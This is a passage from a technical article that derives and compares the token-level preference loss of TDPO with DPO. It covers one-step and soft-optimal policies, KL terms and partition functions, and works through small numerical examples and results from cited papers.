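where $s$ is a prefix from the preference dataset, meaning a prompt plus the opening tokens of a recorded response. The penalty is a reverse KL divergence between two next-token distributions. If the policy equals the reference model, both terms are zero. To score above zero, the policy has to shift probability towards tokens with positive advantages, and the gain has to exceed the penalty for the shift.

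Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, posed the same trade-off about six months earlier, for rewards that arrive only at the end of a response. They multiply the advantage by $\lambda$ rather than the divergence by $\beta$, so their $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. To steer a frozen model during generation, they train a separate scorer to predict the reference value of each possible next prefix, and add its scaled predictions to the model's logits. TDPO instead uses the trade-off to derive a training loss.

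### The solution at one prefix

The reference value is the same for every token that could follow $s$, so replacing $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ changes the objective only by a constant. What remains has the same form as the whole-response problem that DPO solves, with tokens in place of responses. Its solution is

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

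Each prefix now has its own partition function. Zeng and colleagues write the solution as $\pi^*_\theta$, but it is generally a different policy from the $\pi^*$ of the previous section. We call it the "one-step policy" and write it as $\pi^{+}$ to distinguish the two.

In the earlier example, the reference model starts with "Yes" 20% of the time and then adds the rewarded full stop half the time. The reference value after "Yes" is therefore 0.5, which is also the Q-value of "Yes" at the prompt. The Q-value of "No" is 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the partition function at the prompt is $0.2e^{1}+0.8=1.344$, and the one-step policy gives "Yes" a probability of $0.2e^{1}/1.344=0.405$. After "Yes", it gives the full stop a probability of 0.881.

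### Summed rewards and summed advantages

The Bradley-Terry model uses rewards, whereas the objective uses advantages. Lemma 4.4 of the TDPO paper connects them, and the proof works for the advantages of any policy $\pi$. The Bellman equation $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ gives

$$A_\pi(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)$$

Summed over a response, the values telescope as before, which leaves

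$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_\pi(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)-V_\pi(x)$$

The value of the prompt again cancels between the two responses, so

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}A_\pi(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}A_\pi(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right)$$

Under the reference model, the advantages of the two tokens in "Yes." are 0.4 and 0.5, and those in "No." are −0.1 and 0. The totals, 0.9 and −0.1, differ by 1, which is the true reward gap. Under a policy that always writes "Yes!", the full stop in "Yes." has an advantage of 1 and every other token has 0, so the totals still differ by 1. Changing the policy changes how the reward divides among the tokens, but not the difference between the totals.

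Zeng and colleagues state the lemma with a discount factor, but the proof in their appendix leaves the factor out of the equation for $Q_\pi$. This misprint has no effect on TDPO, which doesn't discount rewards.

They describe the lemma as an equivalence between the Bradley-Terry model and the regret preference model, which Knox and colleagues introduced in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The regret model assumes that people judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Its preference probability is the logistic function of the difference in summed advantages under the policy that earns the most reward. The lemma holds for any policy, so it is more general than the regret model.

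Regret and summed reward can imply different preferences between unfinished sequences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two fragments of a task in which each step costs one point. Both last two steps, so each has a summed reward of −2. One follows an optimal route and has zero regret, while the other ends further from the goal and has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts a clear preference for the optimal fragment, while the summed-reward model predicts a tie.

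Knox and colleagues also show that the two models make the same predictions when both sequences start in the same state, both end in terminal states, and each action has only one possible outcome. Complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions. Knox and colleagues' earlier finding that regret explained human preferences between fragments better than summed reward therefore does not favour either model for such responses. If raters compared unfinished responses, the values of the two final prefixes would remain in the formula, and the lemma would fail.

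### Partition functions that do not cancel

A usable loss needs the advantages in terms of probabilities that a language model can compute. Taking the logarithm of the one-step policy and rearranging gives

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{+}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Unlike $Z(x)$ in the whole-response derivation, $Z(s)$ does not cancel between the two responses, because their prefixes differ after the first token where the responses differ.

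For "Yes." and "No.", the term $\beta\log Z$ is 0.148 at the shared prompt, so it cancels when the two responses are compared. At the second token it is 0.717 after "Yes" and 0 after "No", so the difference between the two sums of Q-values still contains 0.717 from this term. Calculating the term directly would require $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every token in the vocabulary at every prefix, and preference data don't include these values.

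*TokenRatio* has the same problem, because it compares individual tokens that follow different prefixes. One version of its method trains a small extra network on the language model's final layer to predict $\log Z(s)$, and corrects each comparison by the difference between the two predictions. The other version uses advantages, which remove the partition function, as in TDPO.

### Subtracting the reference average

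The advantage is $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ minus its average over the reference model's next tokens. Since $\beta\log Z(s)$ is the same for every token after $s$, the averaging leaves it unchanged:

$$V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{+}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Subtracting this equation from the previous one removes the partition function. The remaining average is the log of policy probability over reference probability, taken under the reference model. By definition, that is minus the forward KL divergence, and subtracting it makes the sign positive:

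$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{+}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Unlike the log-ratio, which depends on the chosen token, the KL term depends only on the prefix. Adding it therefore raises the scaled log-ratios of all possible next tokens by the same amount. This makes their average under the reference model zero, as required for the reference model's advantages.

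The equation for $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ also shows what determines the size of the KL term:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\beta\log Z(s)-V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$$

Zhang derives this relation in a more general form. The right-hand side is the log-average-exponential of the Q-values minus their ordinary average. It is zero if every token the reference model might generate has the same Q-value, and it grows as the Q-values spread out. For small spreads, it is roughly the variance of the Q-values divided by $2\beta$. It is also the highest score that any policy can reach on the TDPO objective at that prefix. In the example, it is 0.048 at the prompt and 0.217 after "Yes", where the punctuation determines the reward. It is zero after "No", where the reference model can generate only one token.

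### The preference formula

For a prompt $x$ and a given response $y$, Zeng and colleagues define the sequential KL divergence between two models as the sum of their next-token divergences at the prefixes of that response:

$$D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y;\pi_1\|\pi_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

The sequential KL divergence has a value for each response, unlike the KL divergence over whole responses, which has one value per prompt. In the example, the sequential forward KL is 0.529 for "Yes." and 0.095 for "No.", before multiplying by $\beta$. The average of the sequential divergence over responses sampled from $\pi_1$ equals the whole-response divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2)$, which is 0.182 in the example when $\pi_1$ is the reference model.

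Summing the equation for $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the tokens of a response gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^{+})\right]$$

Call the right-hand side $g(x,y)$, the score of the response. Substituting it into the formula with summed advantages yields Theorem 4.5:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big)$$

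The full calculation for the example is as follows:

| Token | Reference probability | One-step probability | Reference advantage | β × log-ratio | β × forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.048 |
| "." after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.217 |
| "!" after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.119 | −0.5 | −0.717 | 0.217 |
| "No" | 0.8 | 0.595 | −0.1 | −0.148 | 0.048 |
| "." after "No" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

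In every row, the last two columns add up to the advantage. The score of "Yes." is 0.635 + 0.265 = 0.9 and that of "No." is −0.148 + 0.048 = −0.1. These scores differ by 1, which gives the correct preference probability, 0.731. The log-ratios of the one-step policy alone differ by only 0.783, which would give 0.686.

The two responses share the prompt, so the KL term at the first token always cancels. If they also begin with the same ten words, the KL terms and log-ratios for those words cancel too. The sequential KL therefore affects a preference only through prefixes that the responses do not share.

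Zhang obtains the same token-by-token expression in a paper on reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, where the policy that generated the training data replaces the reference model. At the optimum, the reward of each response equals the value of the prompt plus $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios and forward KL terms. This result doesn't involve the Bradley-Terry model, which TDPO uses only to convert the scores of two responses into a preference probability.

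### The sign of δ

Zeng and colleagues write the theorem as $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(u-\delta)$, where $u$ is the scaled log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The other quantity is

$$\delta(x,y_1,y_2)=\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y_2;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)-\beta D_{\mathrm{SeqKL}}(x,y_1;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$$

with $\pi^{+}$ as $\pi$ in the theorem and the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ as $\pi$ in the loss. The order of the responses in $\delta$ is the reverse of their order in $u$. Subtracting $\delta$ thus adds the sequential KL of $y_1$ and subtracts that of $y_2$, in agreement with the scores above. For "Yes." against "No.", $u$ is 0.783 and $\delta$ is 0.048 − 0.265 = −0.217, so $u-\delta=1$.

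The paper's wording, a difference "between two pairs $(x,y_1)$ and $(x,y_2)$", could be read as first minus second. With that order, the example would give 0.783 − 0.217 = 0.566 and a preference probability of 0.638. The PyTorch code in the paper's appendix uses the correct order, the loser's KL minus the winner's.

A larger sequential KL raises a response's score, even though the KL term in the original objective is a penalty. In training, the formula therefore gives the recorded preference a higher probability when the sequential KL is higher along the preferred response or lower along the rejected one. This asymmetry motivated a second version of TDPO's loss.

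*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sequential KL difference to train models that describe images. It adds the winner's sequential KL minus the loser's directly to a loss, and blocks the gradient through the winner's term. Minimising this difference as printed increases the loser's divergence, whereas minimising the TDPO loss reduces it. An implementation that followed the printed formula would therefore apply the KL term in the opposite direction from TDPO.

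### Reverse KL in, forward KL out

The objective contains the reverse KL because the penalty averages over tokens sampled from the policy. The forward KL appears later because the advantage subtracts an average over tokens sampled from the reference model. The derivation does not add a second penalty to the objective, although Zeng and colleagues describe their loss as explicitly introducing a forward KL term. By contrast, an earlier method called f-DPO replaces the reverse KL in DPO's objective with another divergence, such as the forward KL.

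Averaging under another policy would change both the direction and the sign. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, follow much of the same derivation, but with the optimal policy's own advantages. If all their token weights are 1, subtracting the optimal policy's average from the Q-value gives

$$A_{\pi^*}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

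where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in their own derivation. The divergence is now the reverse KL, and it lowers a response's score.

### What the policy-improvement lemma guarantees

Zeng and colleagues justify their objective with a result from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, who credit it to earlier work by Kakade and Langford. It follows from the telescoping sum. The total of the reference advantages in a response is its reward minus $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$. Averaging over the responses that a new policy $\pi$ writes gives

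$$V_\pi(x)-V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If the new policy's average advantage over the reference model is zero or more at every prefix, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the new policy earns at least as much reward on average as the reference model. This is Lemma 4.1 of the TDPO paper.

The one-step policy always meets the condition. It maximises the objective at each prefix, where the reference model scores zero, so it scores at least zero and its average advantage is at least as large as its KL penalty. In the example, the average advantage is 0.102 at the prompt and 0.381 after "Yes". The policy reaches the second prefix with probability 0.405, so the total gain is 0.102 + 0.405 × 0.381 = 0.256, which raises the average reward from 0.1 to 0.356.

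The guarantee is only that average reward will not fall. It doesn't imply that the one-step policy makes the best trade-off between reward and divergence over whole responses. Mudgal and colleagues note that the token-level formulation is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO. The guarantee also doesn't cover a trained network that only approximates the one-step policy. Schulman and colleagues warn that estimation and approximation errors will typically leave some states with a negative average advantage.

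### Prefixes from the dataset

The improvement equation averages over prefixes that the new policy reaches in its own responses. The TDPO objective instead takes prefixes from the dataset, and Zeng and colleagues don't discuss the effect of this substitution.

Similar substitutions are common in reinforcement learning, because the states a new policy will visit depend on the policy itself, which makes direct optimisation difficult. Schulman and colleagues use the states the old policy visits, show that this approximation is accurate to first order around the old policy, and limit how far each update can move. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) likewise uses the states visited by the policy that collected the data, and constrains the new policy to stay close to it. The responses in a preference dataset, however, need not come from the reference model.

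With unlimited model capacity, the substitution is harmless for every prefix that the dataset covers. The network can then choose the next-token probabilities at each prefix independently, and the one-step policy is the best choice at each, however often the prefix occurs. For regression on log-ratios, Zhang similarly proves that any data distribution that covers all the possibilities leads to the same target, provided that the model can represent it. *TokenRatio* claims optimality under the same kind of condition, "sufficient model capacity".

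When a network has limited capacity, its best policy depends on how often each prefix appears in the data. Suppose a small network has to give the same next-token probabilities after two different prefixes. The reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After the first prefix, A has an advantage of 0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. After the second, these are reversed. If the first prefix makes up 90% of the data and $\beta=0.5$, the best shared policy gives A a probability of 0.832. Its average advantage is 0.332 after the first prefix and −0.332 after the second. If the model's own responses reach the second prefix more often than the first, and no other choices affect the reward, its average reward is lower than the reference model's even though it scores better on the objective.

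TDPO uses this objective to define the one-step policy, then fits the resulting preference formula to the recorded verdicts instead of maximising the objective directly. Both methods give the same policy if the network can represent it and there is enough data. Zhang shows, for a related regression loss, that the two methods can give different policies when the class of models is restricted. Maximising the penalised reward minimises the reverse KL from the trained policy to the target, whereas the regression minimises the average squared log-ratio between them, so they can favour different policies when the model can't match the target exactly.

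## Why one derivation keeps a KL term and the other does not

Both preference formulas are exact, but they describe different optimal policies. The soft-optimal policy $\pi^*$ of Rafailov and colleagues is based on the highest reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy could still obtain after each token. The one-step policy $\pi^{+}$ of Zeng and colleagues is based on the average reward that would follow each token if the reference model generated the rest of the response. The KL term corrects a mismatch that this second way of valuing tokens creates at each prefix.

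### Two policies for the same rewards

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either A or B, and the reference model always gives each token a probability of 0.5. The rewards are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB, and $\beta=1$.

If the reference model generates the second token, a response that starts with A gets a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the reference value after A is 1. The reference value after B is also 1. Because these values are equal, the one-step policy gives each first token a probability of 0.5.

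The soft value after A is higher, at $\log(0.5e^2+0.5)=1.434$, because the policy can still raise the probability of the rewarded second token. After B, the second token does not affect the reward, and the soft value is 1. The soft-optimal policy therefore starts with A with probability $e^{1.434}/(e^{1.434}+e^{1})=0.607$.

The policies differ only at the first token. At the second there is no later choice to anticipate, so both give another A a probability of 0.881 after A and 0.5 after B. The totals for each response are:

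| Response | Reward | Soft-optimal log-ratios | One-step log-ratios | One-step forward KL | One-step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.434 | 1 |
| AB | 0 | −1.240 | −1.434 | 0.434 | −1 |
| BA | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the soft-optimal log-ratios fall short of the reward by the prompt's soft value, 1.240. The one-step totals fall short by the prompt's reference value, 1. For AA against BA, both methods recover the true reward gap of 1 and the preference probability of 0.731.

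Applying one policy's formula to the other gives the wrong probability. Without the KL term, the one-step log-ratios differ by 0.566, which gives a probability of 0.638. Adding the forward KL to the soft-optimal log-ratios makes the gap 1.434 and the probability 0.807. For AB against BA, where the true probability is 0.269, the same mistakes give 0.193 and 0.362 respectively. Leaving out the KL term therefore underrates both the good and the bad response that start with A.

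With enough data and a flexible enough network, the DPO loss and TDPO's original loss fit the same preference probabilities equally well, but DPO's policy starts with A 60.7% of the time and TDPO's does so half the time. Preference data therefore cannot show which policy is the better target. Adding the KL term to the loss changes the target policy even if the preferences are known perfectly.

### Why the values cancel in only one derivation

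Both policies have the same form. Let $C(s)$ be the value that a policy assigns to prefix $s$, with $C=0$ for a finished response. The policy is then

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{Z_C(s)}\exp\left(\frac{R(s,a)+C(s')}{\beta}\right)$$

where $s'$ is $s$ with the token $a$ appended and $Z_C(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $C=V^*$ gives the soft-optimal policy, and setting $C=V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the one-step policy. In both cases, the scaled log-ratio of a token is

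$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_C(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(s_t,a_t)+C(s_{t+1})-\beta\log Z_C(s_t)$$

Summing over a response and grouping the terms by prefix gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_C(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z_C(x)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big[C(s_t)-\beta\log Z_C(s_t)\big]$$

For every prefix $s_t$ after the prompt, the token that leads to it adds $C(s_t)$ and the token that follows it subtracts $\beta\log Z_C(s_t)$. With $C=V^*$ these two terms cancel, because the soft value equals $\beta\log Z_C$ by definition. With $C=V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a difference usually remains, because the reference value is an ordinary average, which is usually smaller than $\beta\log Z_C$.

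In the example, the one-step policy adds 1 for reaching the prefix A and subtracts 1.434 at the next token, leaving −0.434. The forward KL term of 0.434 cancels this remainder. The soft-optimal policy adds 1.434 and then subtracts 1.434, so it needs no KL term.

### The KL term as a gap between two averages

The one-step policy's shortfall at each prefix is $\beta\log Z(s)-V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$, which is the size of the KL term from the previous section. With $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for an average over the reference model's next token, that relation becomes

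$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

After A, the log-average-exponential is 1.434 and the ordinary average is 1. After B, both Q-values are 1, so both averages are 1 and the KL term is zero.

Zhang proves this identity for any score used to reweight the reference model, so it also applies to the soft-optimal policy. With $R+V^*$ as the score, it becomes

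$$V^*(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[R(s,a)+V^*(s')\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The soft-optimal policy therefore has a forward KL at every prefix too, but the soft value already includes it. At the prompt in the example, the average on the right is 1.217 and the KL is 0.023, which add up to 1.240. Applying the equation again at each later prefix gives the total difference between the two kinds of value:

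$$V^*(x)-V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The divergence here is over whole responses. In the example it is 0.240, which is 0.023 at the prompt plus half of the 0.434 at the prefix A, because the reference model reaches that prefix half the time.

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives the approximation $\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(Q_{\mathrm{ref}})/(2\beta)$ for the KL term, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\beta^2$ as $\beta$ grows. After A the Q-values are 2 and 0, so their variance is 1. At $\beta=10$ the approximation gives 0.05 and the exact value is 0.0499. At $\beta=1$ the approximation gives 0.5 and the exact value is 0.434. At $\beta=0.1$ the approximation gives 5, far above the exact value of 0.931. The exact value can never exceed the difference between the highest Q-value and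 the average, which is 1 here.

### What happens as β changes

The bounds in Proposition 3.2 of Yuan and colleagues, which they state for running sums of log-ratios, also apply to the soft value:

$$V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\le V^*(s)\le\max_{\text{completions}}\ \sum_{k\ge t}R(s_k,a_k)$$

The lower bound is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The upper bound holds because no average can exceed its largest member. In the example, the soft value after A moves between these bounds as $\beta$ changes:

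| β | Reference value after A | Soft value after A | Soft-optimal probability of A first | One-step probability of A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.050 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.434 | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.931 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

With a strong penalty, the two policies hardly differ because neither can move far from the reference model. With a weak penalty, the soft-optimal policy almost always starts with A, because it can then choose the second A almost every time. The one-step policy would do the same at the second token, but the value it assigns to the first token doesn't reflect this.

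### Terms that average to zero and ratios that average to one

The one-step terms, each a scaled log-ratio plus the KL term, average to zero under the reference model after any prefix. After A, for example, they are 1 and −1. For the soft-optimal policy, the probability ratios always average to one. At the prompt, these ratios are 1.214 for A and 0.786 for B. Their logarithms, 0.194 and −0.240, average to −0.023 rather than zero.

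Both averages hold for any pair of policies, so they can't be used to tell whether training has reached an optimum. The two targets differ in which terms add up to the reward. For the one-step policy, the terms with zero average do, so their running total after a prefix is the average final reward from there minus the prompt's reference value. For the soft-optimal policy, the log-ratios do, and their running total is a difference between log-average-exponentials instead. After the first A, the one-step total is 1 − 1 = 0, and the soft-optimal total is 1.434 − 1.240 = 0.194.

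DPO training often makes even the preferred responses less probable, and the negative average of the log-ratios helps explain why. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio under the reference model is minus the forward KL, so it starts at zero and must become negative once the policy moves away from that model. Developers commonly build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If it matches their distribution, their average log-probability must fall during training. In practice the match is only approximate, so the average should tend to fall but may not for every dataset.

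### Where the KL terms cancel

The KL terms cancel at every prefix the two responses share. This includes the prefix at which the responses diverge, because a prefix does not contain the token chosen after it. The log-ratios cancel only for the tokens before the responses diverge.

AA and AB diverge at their last token, so no KL terms remain. Under either policy, the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 2, which is the true reward gap and gives a preference probability of 0.881. AA and BA diverge at the first token. Their KL terms at the prompt cancel, but the term after A remains because the term after B is zero. Their last terms do not cancel even though both responses end in A, because that token follows a different prefix in each.

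### When the two policies coincide

Zhang shows that the one-step and soft-optimal policies assign the same probabilities to complete responses only if the one-step policy's sequential forward KL is the same for every response to the prompt. If it varies, the one-step policy gives relatively less probability to responses with a high sequential KL, which pass through prefixes where the choice of token matters a lot. In the example, AA has probability 0.440 under the one-step policy and 0.534 under the soft-optimal policy.

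A small change to the rewards makes the policies identical. Suppose each A earns 1 and each B earns 0, so the rewards for AA, AB, BA and BB are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The second choice is then worth the same after either first token, and its forward KL is 0.120 either way. Both policies choose A first with probability 0.731. Ordinary text is unlikely to be so regular, since some openings constrain the rest of a response far more than others.

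### The case for the soft-optimal policy

The soft-optimal policy is by definition the best one for the objective of RLHF and DPO, average reward minus the KL penalty over whole responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a standard formula for how far any other policy falls short:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $J$ is the objective for one prompt. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same shortfall as a sum of next-token divergences along the responses that $\pi$ itself generates. In the two-token example, the one-step policy has an average reward of 1.381 and a penalty of 0.164, for a net score of 1.217. The soft-optimal policy scores 1.462 − 0.222 = 1.240. The whole difference of 0.023 comes from the first token, the only place where the policies disagree.

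The loss can be much larger. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a task in which going left always earns 0.1. After going right, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The reference value is therefore 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the one-step policy always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft-optimal policy goes right and earns 1. If the reference model goes each way half the time and $\beta=0.1$, the soft-optimal policy goes right with probability 0.998 and the one-step policy with probability 0.378.

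They also state that the one-step policy has the higher KL divergence in this task if the reference model goes left much less often than right. Their calculation counts only the first choice. After that choice, the soft-optimal policy must take a branch that the reference model takes 5% of the time, which adds $\log 20\approx3.0$ to its divergence. The claim therefore holds only if the reference model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

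Zhou and colleagues also tested the two kinds of value on mathematics problems. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to estimate soft values and used it to steer a larger frozen model. They compared this with controlled decoding, a method from Mudgal and colleagues that steers with reference values.

| Problems and frozen model | Unsteered accuracy | Steered by reference values: accuracy, KL | Steered by soft values: accuracy, KL |
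|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K), Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8%, 6.39 | 78.4%, 2.65 |
| Grade-school (GSM8K), Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5%, 7.43 | 85.1%, 3.67 |
| Competition (MATH), Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9%, 15.27 | 27.1%, 7.14 |
| Competition (MATH), Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3%, 26.8 | 46.7%, 8.69 |

Accuracy rose only slightly, but the divergence fell by about half or more. The theory can explain this. Each answer is either right or wrong, so if the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, the reference value is $p$ and the soft value is $\beta\log(1-p+pe^{1/\beta})$. The soft value rises with $p$, so both methods rank the next tokens in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the better ones. At $\beta=0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies a token's weight by 1.8 under the soft-optimal policy and by 55 under the one-step policy. Steering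 by reference values therefore moves the policy far from the reference model even when the choice is between good options.

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence, because the methods differed in other ways. Controlled decoding fitted its values by squared error on a fixed dataset, whereas Zhou and colleagues fitted a distribution of rewards and collected new data in a second round. In their ablations on validation problems, these two changes together raised accuracy by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. On the test problems, the two methods differed by 0.6 and 1.4 points. The experiment also steered a frozen model with estimated values, so it did not test the preference losses of DPO or TDPO.

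### The case for the one-step policy

With exact values, the one-step policy never earns less than the reference model on average, and it doesn't require knowing how a better policy would continue. Its values are also easier to estimate, because the reward of a single completion by the reference model is an unbiased estimate of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Zhang shows that estimating a soft value from the log-average-exponential of sampled rewards gives too low a figure on average, and that rare high rewards matter more as $\beta$ shrinks. In the left-or-right task, there is a 36% chance that 20 completions from the right branch all earn nothing. Both estimates would then be 0, but the true soft value at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.701 and the true reference value is 0.05.

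This advantage matters for methods that estimate values explicitly, but it is not a reason to prefer TDPO to DPO, because neither loss requires an estimate of either value.

The one-step policy makes more sense if training repeats. Zhang identifies it as a single step of policy mirror descent, an algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy, using each result as the reference for the next step. In the two-token example, the first step leaves the probability of opening with A at 0.5 but raises the probability of a second A to 0.881. The average reward after an opening A is now 1.762, so the next step raises the probability of that opening to 0.682. Repeated training therefore updates the opening using rewards from the improved continuation, but each new penalty measures distance from the latest policy rather than from the original reference model.

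Random tool outputs give another reason to work with next-token choices. In the earlier case of a model with a single possible action, suppose the tool returns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every policy then earns 0.5 on average, but the whole-response formula for $\pi^*$ gives a prompt value of 0.620 at $\beta=1$ because it raises the probability of a reward of 1. The one-step policy is still attainable because it changes only the model's own choices. Soft values can also leave the tool's behaviour unchanged if one averages over its true probabilities at each step.

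## Checking what is assumed about how reward accumulates

The two derivations have different objectives but make the same assumptions about reward. A response's reward is the undiscounted sum of its token rewards. The two responses being compared must start from the same prompt and end where no further reward is possible, and appending a given token to a given prefix must always produce the same next prefix. Raters must choose between the responses as the Bradley-Terry model describes, based on their total rewards. The loss also assumes that the trained policy can stand in for the optimal one.

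### Every response reward is a sum of token rewards

Treating a response's reward as a sum of token rewards doesn't restrict what that reward can be, even though the quality of an essay is hardly the sum of the quality of its words. Any reward $r(x,y)$ for complete responses can be written as such a sum by assigning all of it to the last token and zero to the others. This works because a token's reward may depend on the whole prefix, which at the last token contains the rest of the response. The sum can therefore represent the judgements of a rater who penalises a contradiction between the first sentence and the last, as well as those of one who counts spelling mistakes.

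Writing the reward as a sum of token rewards would limit which response rewards are possible if each token's reward could depend only on the token and its position. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, the responses AA, AB, BA and BB have rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1. Such token rewards would require $r(\mathrm{AA})+r(\mathrm{BB})=r(\mathrm{AB})+r(\mathrm{BA})$, but the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.

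Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the state often leaves out the history. A robot's position doesn't show whether it picked up a key before it reached the door, so a reward for doing these in order can't be a function of position and action alone. *RLAF* (2025) handles such non-Markovian rewards with a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks completed subtasks and generates preferences between stretches of behaviour. The paper proves that the learned policy is close to optimal for the true objective if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently. Text generation doesn't need the automaton because its state, the prefix, already contains the history.

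*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model to score every prefix of a response, and rewards each token with the change in score that it causes. This reward is an ordinary function of state and action, because the prefix before the token is the state and the prefix after it is the state plus the chosen token. *RED* nevertheless describes these token rewards as non-Markovian, on the grounds that each one depends on two successive prefixes.

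### Totals and averages

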